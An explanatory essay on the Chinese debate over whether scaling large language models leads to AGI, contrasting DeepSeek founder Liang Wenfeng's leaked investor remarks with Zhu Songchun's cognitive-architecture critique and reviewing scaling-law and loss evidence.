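# The Chinese debate over whether large language models lead to artificial general intelligence

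## What the debate is about and who takes part

Chinese scientists, company founders and officials disagree about whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can. Some expect AGI to come from scaling, which means giving the models more parameters, data and computation. Others think general intelligence needs something scaling does not supply, such as a designed structure of goals and reasoning, a body, or mechanisms copied from the brain. Many people partly agree with both views.

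In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told investors that his company believes in scaling and that only a shortage of computing power stops it from going further. His remarks come from Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, a transcript that began to circulate two months later. In July Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told an interviewer that scaling cannot reach AGI. Xiaojing (2026) reported the interview for Tencent's technology news service in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Zhu Songchun: China's AI industry should not let a 'Musk faith' lead it astray"). Zhu had made the same case well before then. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, quote him comparing the country's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon.

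Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) says that Bloomberg had not verified it either. The article also reports that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated at seeing his comments to investors online, which makes it less likely that the transcript was entirely invented. Bloomberg had already reported, separately from the transcript, that Liang promised investors to pursue AGI ahead of short-term revenue. So there is good evidence that Liang is aiming for AGI, but somewhat weaker evidence for his exact words on scaling.

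### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. Today's models are based on the transformer, a design that Google engineers proposed in 2017 and that learns which parts of a text are relevant to which others. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run terabytes of text through the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more probable. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the model. It learns them, to whatever extent it does, because they improve its predictions. Much of the Chinese debate is about how much a model can learn this way.

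The largest Chinese models now have trillions of parameters, but many use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much a model costs to run.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to pass a test. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates an example that Tang Jie, founder of the Beijing company Zhipu, gave at a summit in January 2026. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, did well at coding, but when users asked it for a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies, it wrote a program full of bugs. Zhipu then trained the model by letting it act in a large number of real programming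 environments, and also gave it worked examples. Tang credited this training with high scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software.

The second stage has changed what people mean by scaling. In 2023 the word mostly meant a bigger network and more text. By March 2026 Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, was arguing that scaling was no longer a matter of adding resources (Li 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*). Yang wanted models that learn more from each token, handle longer texts and work in groups. A critic who rejected scaling in 2023 and a founder who defends it in 2026 may therefore be talking about different methods.

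An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor and responding to the results. Moonshot's Kimi K2 can make two or three hundred tool calls in one job. Agents are still poor at continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training without losing earlier knowledge. Liang and Tang both name this as a gap.

### The Chinese term and its two readings

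The usual Chinese word for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, can mean either "general" or "for general use", as in a general-purpose computer. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that translators choose between "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence" according to context. An official who promotes 通用人工智能 may want a machine that matches people in every area, or only a model that many industries can use.

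Chinese policy documents rarely make clear whether 通用人工智能 means human-level AI or just general-purpose AI. The consultancy Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) counts China's 2017 AI plan as an early official mention of AGI, but adds that the country had not made AGI a national goal. In March 2026 the new five-year plan included a short phrase about exploring development paths for 通用人工智能, and readers on the forum LessWrong argued over it in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One objected that the phrase was nothing new and that "general-purpose" was the better translation, citing an article which argues that the 2017 plan had no goal of building AGI. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the five-year plan's priorities. Both points can be right,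 since the plan may commit substantial money to something short of human-level AI.

The "general-purpose" reading poorly matches what some speakers mean by AGI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used it in translating a January 2025 interview with Zhu (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), but Zhu means something much closer to a human being. He said in July 2026 that AGI is in essence "making a person" (造人), according to ITHome's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026). His institute has built Tong Tong, a simulated child who began with toys on a desktop and has since moved to a simulated apartment, a kindergarten and a town. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent in remarks published in *What is AGI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs.

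Liang told his investors that people define AGI differently and that this need not stop DeepSeek from pursuing it. By his own practical standard, AGI without a body should be able to help build its next version, and AGI with a body should be able to build the next robot. Zhu's system, Tong Tong, is far from meeting that standard. By Zhu's standard, a model that writes superb software has made little progress toward AGI if it has never grown up in a world, even a simulated one. The two men could agree on every fact about each other's systems and still give opposite answers about how near AGI is. Definitions also vary within companies, so Geopolitechs treats most corporate statements about AGI as personal views. A MiniMax executive told the Shanghai Forum that the company had worked from its own "very unique" definition since its first day.

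### Four questions that people run together

Even people who share a definition may be answering different questions when they argue about language models and AGI.

The boldest of these claims is that scaling alone is enough, and few of the Chinese participants make it outright. In The Low Down's English-language *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an investor suggests to Liang that further scaling of language models would suffice, and he answers only that he sees no upper limit so far. That is a weaker claim, since a model can keep improving for years without ever gaining some particular ability. Tang Jie has made the distinction explicitly. Hannas and colleagues report that he thinks scaling has a long way to go but does not by itself guarantee AGI.

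Someone who thinks scaling is not enough to reach AGI may still regard language models as a necessary part of it. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to integrate them with brain-inspired and embodied systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences starts instead with networks whose units exchange timed pulses, as neurons do. He holds that only an AI that mirrors the brain's structure and evolution can be truly meaningful and beneficial. If Zeng is right, the finished system may not include a language model.

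The debate is also about speed. Scaling might eventually work but still be slower than other routes, especially for a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. In the interview that Yuan summarised, Zhu urged China to pursue several routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from small amounts of data. Liang also ranks the routes by effort. He would leave robots until late, when AI can do much of the work of developing them, and he told investors that people who prefer another order are not wrong.

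Finally, people disagree about whether AGI is the right goal. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the central government's "AI Plus" policy, is mainly about spreading AI through nearly every industry between 2025 and 2035, although it also supports research on various paths. An official can carry out that programme with today's models without having an opinion on AGI. Zhu defends AGI as a goal against people who, in his view, have not studied it, and complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money.

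### The participants

The company laboratories are the most visible group. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI" and set up the laboratory a month later, according to Fortune (2025). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wants to overtake the leading foreign laboratories and become the world's leading AGI company, according to an internal letter quoted in *从追赶到“摸高”，中国大模型的AGI征途* (Zhang, 2026). Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and speaks of climbing the highest peak of AGI, though nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. MiniMax has worked on video, voice, music and AI characters as well as text. *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (Liu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, expects AGI to come from repeated improvement in algorithms, data, computing power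 and engineering. Alibaba and Tencent, which also have large businesses to serve, take part mainly through their researchers. In January 2026 the best known were Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, who had come to Tencent from OpenAI.

Most of the prominent sceptics work at state-backed institutes. Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that language models trained on big data are a dead end. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence pursues a wider range of approaches. At its June 2026 conference it presented a model that handles text and images together, a "brain" for robots and a neuroscience model, according to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences houses Zeng's laboratory and a brain science centre under the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who thinks learning rules taken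 from biology could improve or replace the algorithm that trains today's networks.

The companies are not clearly separate from the state. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, is also a Tsinghua professor and a leading figure at the Beijing Academy, and DeepSeek's investors include a national AI fund.

Officials have mostly avoided taking a side. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures on AGI that Hannas and colleagues take as evidence of a deliberately diverse strategy. Of the five items in the section they discuss, four concern large models, and the fifth calls for new paths, including embodied and brain-inspired AI. This suggests that large models are the main priority and the other approaches are a hedge, although the number of items doesn't show how funding is divided. The sceptical statements collected by Hannas and colleagues also need to be read with some care, because they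 went looking for criticism of language models and published in January 2025, before that year's results.

Journalists, analysts and newsletter writers also join the debate, and much of the record depends on them. A technology influencer's account released the transcript of the January 2026 summit, and Liang's remarks reached the public only through a leak. Military authors approach the subject through "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), their term for war in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions, and some of them ask what AGI would change.

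### From ChatGPT to trillion-parameter models

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and China responded quickly. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, discussed 通用人工智能, and by August Alibaba had begun to release Qwen models that anyone could download. In 2024 Moonshot's Kimi became popular because it could take in very long documents. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, V3 in December and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, in January 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and the extra cost of turning it into R1 at about $294,000. Both sides of the debate could use those figures, which showed that language models still had easy gains left and that clever methods could replace some computing power.

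Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters. Zhipu listed its shares in January 2026. MiniMax released M3 in June, and Zhipu then released GLM-5.2. Liu observes that companies that had started in different directions were by then all selling coding and agents. On 17 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own demonstrations, K3 took about two hours to finish a research programming task that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Zhu's interview appeared four days later, and Liang's transcript went viral the same week.

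## The case that scaling large models leads to AGI

Liang's remarks to his investors contain most of an argument that scaling leads to AGI, although he did not lay it out formally. It has four premises:

1. A model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers give it more parameters, data and computation.
2. A model that predicts text better can also do more kinds of work.
3. Developers can add reasoning, agents and continual learning to the same models, without starting again from a different design.
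4. The resulting models can do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

Whether models can help build their successors mainly affects how soon AGI arrives, while the other premises determine whether it arrives by this route at all. The evidence is very good for the regular fall in errors, but there is almost none yet for continual learning.

### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers measure a model's prediction errors by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers repeat this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect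 predictor has a loss of zero. Some authors call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

The loss also gives the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. Zimubang's *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) calculates that this number is 2.7 for a model with a loss of 0.99 and 2.1 for one with a loss of 0.76.

In 2020 a team that included the physicist Jared Kaplan found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters. The programming podcast CoRecursive still uses the team's plots to explain why adding more chips worked. Two years later researchers at DeepMind put model size and data into one formula:

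L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which name comes after "my sister is called". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers find the constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to the results. They can then estimate the loss of a large model before training it.

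Suppose, for simplicity, that E is 1.7, A is 200, B is 800 and both exponents are 0.3. Ten to the power 0.3 is about 2, so making the network ten times larger halves the size term, and using ten times as much text halves the data term. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to N times D.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
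| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 10,000 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.2, and the next lowers it by only 0.1. The balance between network size and the amount of text also matters, because with just 1 trillion tokens, no network of any size gets the loss below 1.9.

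The formula can forecast that a model's loss will be 1.8, but not whether a model with that loss can prove theorems or run a company's accounts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, and it holds only for one method of training and one kind of text. Better methods change its constants. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. So a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can still reduce its models' loss, though more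 slowly than one that also buys more chips.

### Whether lower loss brings broader ability

One argument for scaling is that better prediction should bring general ability. Zimubang recalls an example about a detective novel from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. To predict the name the detective gives on the last page, a model must have followed the plot. Sutskever's successor, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that modern AI gets its intelligence from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness the result.

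Pachocki supported this by publishing the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, describes the abilities Pachocki matches to each figure. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began to solve long-standing open problems one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot name them. He matched the earlier abilities to the figures only after they had appeared. The later models also had far more reinforcement learning, so the abilities at 0.76 did not come from lower loss alone.

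The loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about one year at the new pace, compared with almost seven at the old one. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

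In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures partly fit this. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. So some of the speed-up is probably catching up. Even so, it is evidence against the view that OpenAI's flat years showed pretraining had run out of gains.

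OpenAI's curve can't confirm the scaling formula, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from scale and how much from better methods. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. He objects, among other things, that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code.

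Loss tracks ability less closely than Pachocki's list suggests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern over a longer period, with OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still improved. On the index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December.

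The reverse has happened in 2026. Loss has fallen sharply, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either Epoch's index or its own. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when working through a problem, so scores can rise while loss stays flat, and loss can fall while scores stay flat. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a middle position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

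The best attempt to separate the two influences uses models with published weights, the kind that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot release. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss. Together these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the leading open models. So about half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) came without any fall in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on ordinary web text, which weakens Ord's objection about code. But the sample is small and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's machine.

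Lower loss does seem to bring broader ability, but it accounts for only part of the progress. This is a bigger problem for the view that pretraining is all that matters than for Liang's argument, which depends just as much on what developers add to a model after pretraining.

### Liang's staircase

Tencent Technology's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, one of the fuller accounts of Liang's remarks to his investors, reports that he described the route to AGI as a staircase. The language model is the bottom step. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the step for 2025, and agents are the step for 2026. Liang argued that no step was wasted, because agents use chain of thought, which in turn uses the language model. Next come continual learning, then a model that can develop its own successor, and finally embodied AI that can do housework and look after the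 elderly.

Continual learning matters so much to Liang because of what he thinks today's models lack. If someone describes a problem clearly and supplies all the background and instructions, he said, AI already does better than people. But hardly anyone can supply all the background to a real job. A new employee picks it up over a couple of months at the company, and a model that could do the same could replace employees in general. Liang does not think AI is short of taste or intuition. (Yang Zhilin had told the January summit that the next models would need more "taste".)

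Liang said that no one in the world had found a good method for this step, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, a collection of his remarks in the Chinese technology newsletter *elsewhere*. When an investor asked when a breakthrough might come and what it would need, he answered that learning is a problem and not a single technique, and that many people are working on it. The published summary of his answer gives no date for a breakthrough. In January, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems such as pretraining, and that if you ask someone to explore continual learning, people don't know whether it can even be done. Chain of thought and agents show that developers can add major abilities to a language model, but they are little evidence that this particular ability will follow.

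Liang calls the step after continual learning a singularity, but says the change will probably be gradual and fairly long. A model that keeps learning could do everything people can do, including AI research, and progress would then speed up because each model would help build the next. DeepSeek already designs for this. Liang said its first aim is a model that is useful to its own developers, which he called the fastest way to AGI. The idea has some support from OpenAI, where, according to Yang Liang, Pachocki reports that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and thinks an avalanche of basic advances could come as early as 2027. But a model can contribute ideas long before it can run the whole research process, and neither Liang nor Pachocki claims that a model can do that yet.

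Liang leaves robots until late, but he thinks embodied AI will eventually be essential because ordinary people need food, clothing and housing more than they need anything on a computer. Building it now, without help from better AI, would take a lot of data and manual labour.

Video generation does not appear on the staircase. Liang told investors he found it strange that, when it first became popular, people talked as if a company that did not offer it was not an AI company. He said video generation is a good business but has nothing to do with the roadmap for intelligence, and DeepSeek takes up only what is on the roadmap. He didn't explain why it is not on the roadmap, but the reason may be that each step of the staircase uses the ones below it, and none uses a video generator. He similarly treats images and sound as components that matter to users but are not intelligence itself. Tang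 Jie disagrees about images and sound. At the January summit he made combining sight, sound and other senses a priority for 2026, because he thinks AI needs it to carry out long tasks and to enter the physical world.

World models, which predict how an environment will change, are also not part of DeepSeek's main line of work. Liang's reasons for this are less certain, because the published versions of his remarks differ. In *Elsewhere*'s version, he says that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. In Tencent Technology's version, he says only that other companies judge differently and that world models are not the most important thing at this stage, which leaves room to pursue them later.

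### How far to trust the transcript

The business news site Huxiu published the text on 23 July from a PDF circulating online, which dates the meeting to 20 May. Someone had produced the text with speech recognition and tidied it with AI, without marking the speakers. Huxiu had not checked it against a recording and warned readers that names, numbers and wording could be wrong.

On the same day, National Business Daily published a better-sourced condensed version, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026). It reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. It describes a session of 3 hours and 44 minutes, in which Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions. An investor in the round was in a position to know, but the confirmation comes from a single unnamed institution, which may not have checked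 every line of the full 34,000-character text.

Some of the published versions of Liang's remarks share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Tencent Technology and National Business Daily both report him as saying that "general intelligence" (通用智能) will be easy once continual learning works. Tencent Technology's version adds that building it by hand today takes a lot of data and labour. He was almost certainly talking about embodied intelligence (具身智能), which fits the argument and which speech-recognition software could easily have mistranscribed. The two outlets probably worked from the same machine-made document. Tencent, which owns Tencent Technology, had invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, but the outlet does not claim to have checked its text with anyone who was there.

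*Elsewhere* is a partly independent source. It published 52 remarks on 22 July and said that it had gathered them from several sources over the previous month, and that the wording might differ slightly from the original. Its version has the same staircase, with the steps in the same order, and the same dismissal of video generation, so those points are fairly reliable. The remarks are not reliable evidence for single words or figures, or for anything that depends on the difference between "unimportant" and "unimportant for now".

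### What the laboratories say and what they have done

DeepSeek's conduct fits Liang's words, at least by his own account. He told investors that a few people maintain its paid service, with no sales staff or customer support, and that researchers can spend half their time as they choose. He also said he would not set prices to maximise profit. DeepSeek's belief in scaling is harder to judge from its behaviour. Liang said that it chose the size of its models by working out what it could afford, and that Silicon Valley's talk of a limit to scaling did not apply to Chinese companies, which had never got that far. That is a good reason for DeepSeek to keep scaling, but it also means the company can't know whether there is a limit.

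Yang Zhilin's reason for pursuing AGI goes well beyond business. At the January summit he quoted a conversation with Moonshot's model, Kimi, to the effect that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. His technical bet is narrower, and he explains it in terms of loss. Transformers beat older networks called LSTMs mainly on long texts, where their loss is much lower, and agents need to handle long texts. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the talk, Moonshot used an optimiser called Muon, an algorithm for adjusting the parameters, to get twice as much learning from each token. In the scaling formula this works roughly like doubling D, which in the example above would cut the data term by about a fifth. Moonshot has also developed an architecture, Kimi Linear, that runs six to ten times faster. The company's releases have followed this approach quite closely.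 Kimi K3 is much larger than K2, accepts a million tokens at once and, according to Liu, beat several closed models on a ranking of front-end programming.

Tang Jie is less certain that today's methods are enough. At the summit he distinguished between scaling the known, which means adding data and looking for the ceiling, and scaling the unknown, which means finding new paradigms. He wrote his internal letter of 2026, 巨浪已来 ("The great wave has arrived"), after Zhipu had listed its shares and done well with coding. According to Liu, Tang again told staff to "reach higher" (摸高) and directed them to long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves, which is close to the upper part of Liang's staircase. The best evidence of his commitment is a decision from 2019. His laboratory at Tsinghua was then internationally successful in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways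 of working with networks of linked facts, but it put both on hold and moved everyone to large models, three years before ChatGPT made that the obvious choice. GLM-5.2's emphasis on coding and long tasks also fits the letter, although Zhipu's revenue in 2025 came mostly from a more ordinary business.

MiniMax has bet on variety. Yan Junjie calls himself a "second-rate researcher" and believes a first-rate organisation can outdo a team that relies on a few geniuses. He also thinks intelligence should grow through use by ordinary people, with constant feedback and correction, and MiniMax's products follow from that. About two thirds of its revenue in 2025 came from consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the character app Talkie, so Yan built a business on something Liang considers irrelevant to intelligence. MiniMax took in $79 million that year and spent $253 million on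 research and development. A company that only wanted to sell video could presumably have spent less. But MiniMax, like its rivals, has turned to coding and agents, which suggests it now also sees agents as the next step, or at least as where the customers are.

Alibaba's stated goal is the most ambitious. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. Wu's goal would need spending on that scale, but a cloud company would want data centres even if superintelligence never arrived.

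Alibaba's Qwen models look more like the work of a company with many customers. Lin Junyang told the summit that his team made a model of three to four billion parameters because phone manufacturers asked for one, and that it expanded its language coverage, now 119 languages and dialects, after hearing from users in Korea and Pakistan. He said OpenAI and other American laboratories put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research, while meeting delivery commitments used up most of his side's computing power.

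## The objection that language models lack a cognitive architecture

Zhu Songchun rejects the assumption behind Liang's staircase, that developers can keep adding abilities to a language model. In his view, a language model learns which words tend to go together, while general intelligence needs an understanding of cause and effect, goals that the system sets for itself, and values that make some goals worth pursuing. A cognitive architecture is a designed structure of perception, memory, goals and reasoning within which a system learns, and Zhu argues that training can't give a system abilities for which its architecture has no place. He thinks language models lack the right architecture and concludes that scaling them will never produce AGI.

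He has argued this since ChatGPT appeared, and Xiaojing notes that his core judgement has not changed. Language models are very different now, so parts of the argument can be checked.

### The brain in a vat

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) takes its title from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A brain floats in nutrients, and a powerful computer wired to its nerves gives it the experience of an ordinary life. The brain can speak fluently about vats, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" does not refer to real vats, because nothing has ever connected the word with one. Ma and colleagues think a language model's words similarly lack what philosophers call grounding, because its training relates symbols only to other symbols and never to things.

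To illustrate this, they started a conversation between two copies of GPT-4 with the remark "It is hot today". Within a few exchanges the copies were only thanking each other and wishing each other a good day. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant and the copies had no task to discuss.

They also cite a more revealing experiment, which Zhu helped write up. The researchers replaced words in logic puzzles about bears, cows and dogs with meaningless codes but kept the logic the same, so that "the bear likes the dog" became "the e4 likes the e5". GPT-4's score fell from 79% to 69% on deduction and from 53% to 9% on induction (inferring a rule from examples). A system that reasoned purely from the form of a puzzle would have done equally well on both versions.

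The vat comparison fits today's agents less well. When Zhipu trains a model in real programming environments, the model writes a program, runs it and receives the error message if it crashes, so its words about the program are connected to something outside the text. This connection covers software but not the physical world. Still, it suggests that grounding is a matter of degree and that developers can add some of it to a language model. Zhu doesn't accept this. In a speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he still called the language model a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or a grasp of causes.

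### Three criteria for AGI

Zhu argues that AGI must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself, and act from its own values. He describes the ability to find tasks with a colloquial phrase, 眼里有活儿, which Yuan's interview translates as "seeing what needs to be done". People say it of someone who notices a chore without being told.

His reason for demanding an unlimited range is that no number of tasks seems to be enough. If a system that can do 100 tasks is not general, it is hard to see why the 101st would make it so. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, a paper that Zhu co-wrote, make the idea precise. They define a task as a pair:

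T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i}

Each φ is a set of states of the world that count as the same for the task. Suppose the task is to move a cup away from the edge of a table, and f measures the cup's distance from the edge. The initial set might contain every state in which that distance is 1 centimetre, and the target set might contain every state in which it is 20 centimetres, regardless of what else is in the room. Since features like distance vary continuously and combine freely, one can define infinitely many tasks.

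This is a good argument against defining AGI by a checklist, but the criterion is impossible to confirm because nobody can test infinitely many tasks. Peng and colleagues accept that a practical test has to use a finite sample. If a language model and a simulated child both passed 10,000 varied tasks, the results would be equally strong evidence that each met the criterion.

Zhu sums up the difference between the two approaches as "big data, small task" against "small data, big task". A language model reads trillions of tokens to do one small task, predicting the next token. A child sees far less data but has to learn to live in a family and a town. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu writes that he helped pioneer the big-data approach at American universities from the early 1990s and has argued for the other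 since 2010, long before ChatGPT. His objection is weakest in treating next-word prediction as a small task. The task is simple to describe, but Sutskever's example of the detective novel suggests that doing it really well could require a good deal of understanding.

### Architecture, capabilities and values

Zhu's alternative is a framework called CUV. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U is the agent's capabilities, such as seeing, speaking, moving and learning. V is its values, which determine its goals. Zhu describes every possible AGI system as a point in the space these three define. He would presumably rate a language model high on the language capabilities in U and very low on V.

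The values in V are preferences that persist from one task to the next, such as preferring tidiness to mess. They differ from "value" in reinforcement learning, which depends on the task and means the reward an agent can expect from a situation if it follows a given policy. Peng and colleagues arrange the values in V in five levels, from survival up to the good of the group. In their account, a value sets a goal, and an understanding of causes narrows down the ways of reaching it. For example, hunger gives a monkey the goal of getting bananas. Gravity rules out jumping two metres to reach them, so the monkey climbs the tree.

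Zhu thinks a system's cognitive architecture limits its abilities. He told Xiaojing that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training can take an animal beyond the limits of its own. He compared scaling to a student who gets many exam papers in advance but never builds a structure of knowledge. In early 2024, he also compared it to climbing Everest to reach the moon, where the climber gets higher and slightly nearer but can't get there by climbing.

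Zhu's Everest comparison depends on the assumption that AGI is beyond the limits of the transformer architecture. Architectures plausibly have limits, just as a cat could not learn algebra however it was taught, but that doesn't show where the limits of a particular architecture are. To reach his conclusion, Zhu needs to show that a transformer cannot acquire goals, values or an understanding of causes through training. He mostly argues that its designers did not build them in, but language models learned grammar even though nobody built that in either.

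### A cup on the edge of a table

Peng and colleagues propose a simple test of values. Testers put an agent in a room where a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. They give the agent no instructions and watch whether it moves the cup.

In Zhu's view, a language model would fail because it has no reason to act. If asked whether the cup was safe, it would answer correctly, but it has no values of its own that would lead it to set itself a task when it saw the cup. A larger model would have the same problem.

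Liang's remarks suggest another prediction, since he thinks models mostly lack the background to a job. Given a camera, a good enough robot arm and a standing instruction to keep the flat safe, a model should move the cup. It would make mistakes in cases like the grandmother's cup, which she keeps near the edge because she can't reach any further. A human carer would learn that within a week, while a model without continual learning would keep moving it. Both men would therefore expect today's models to be poor carers, but Liang would try to fix them with continual learning and Zhu with values.

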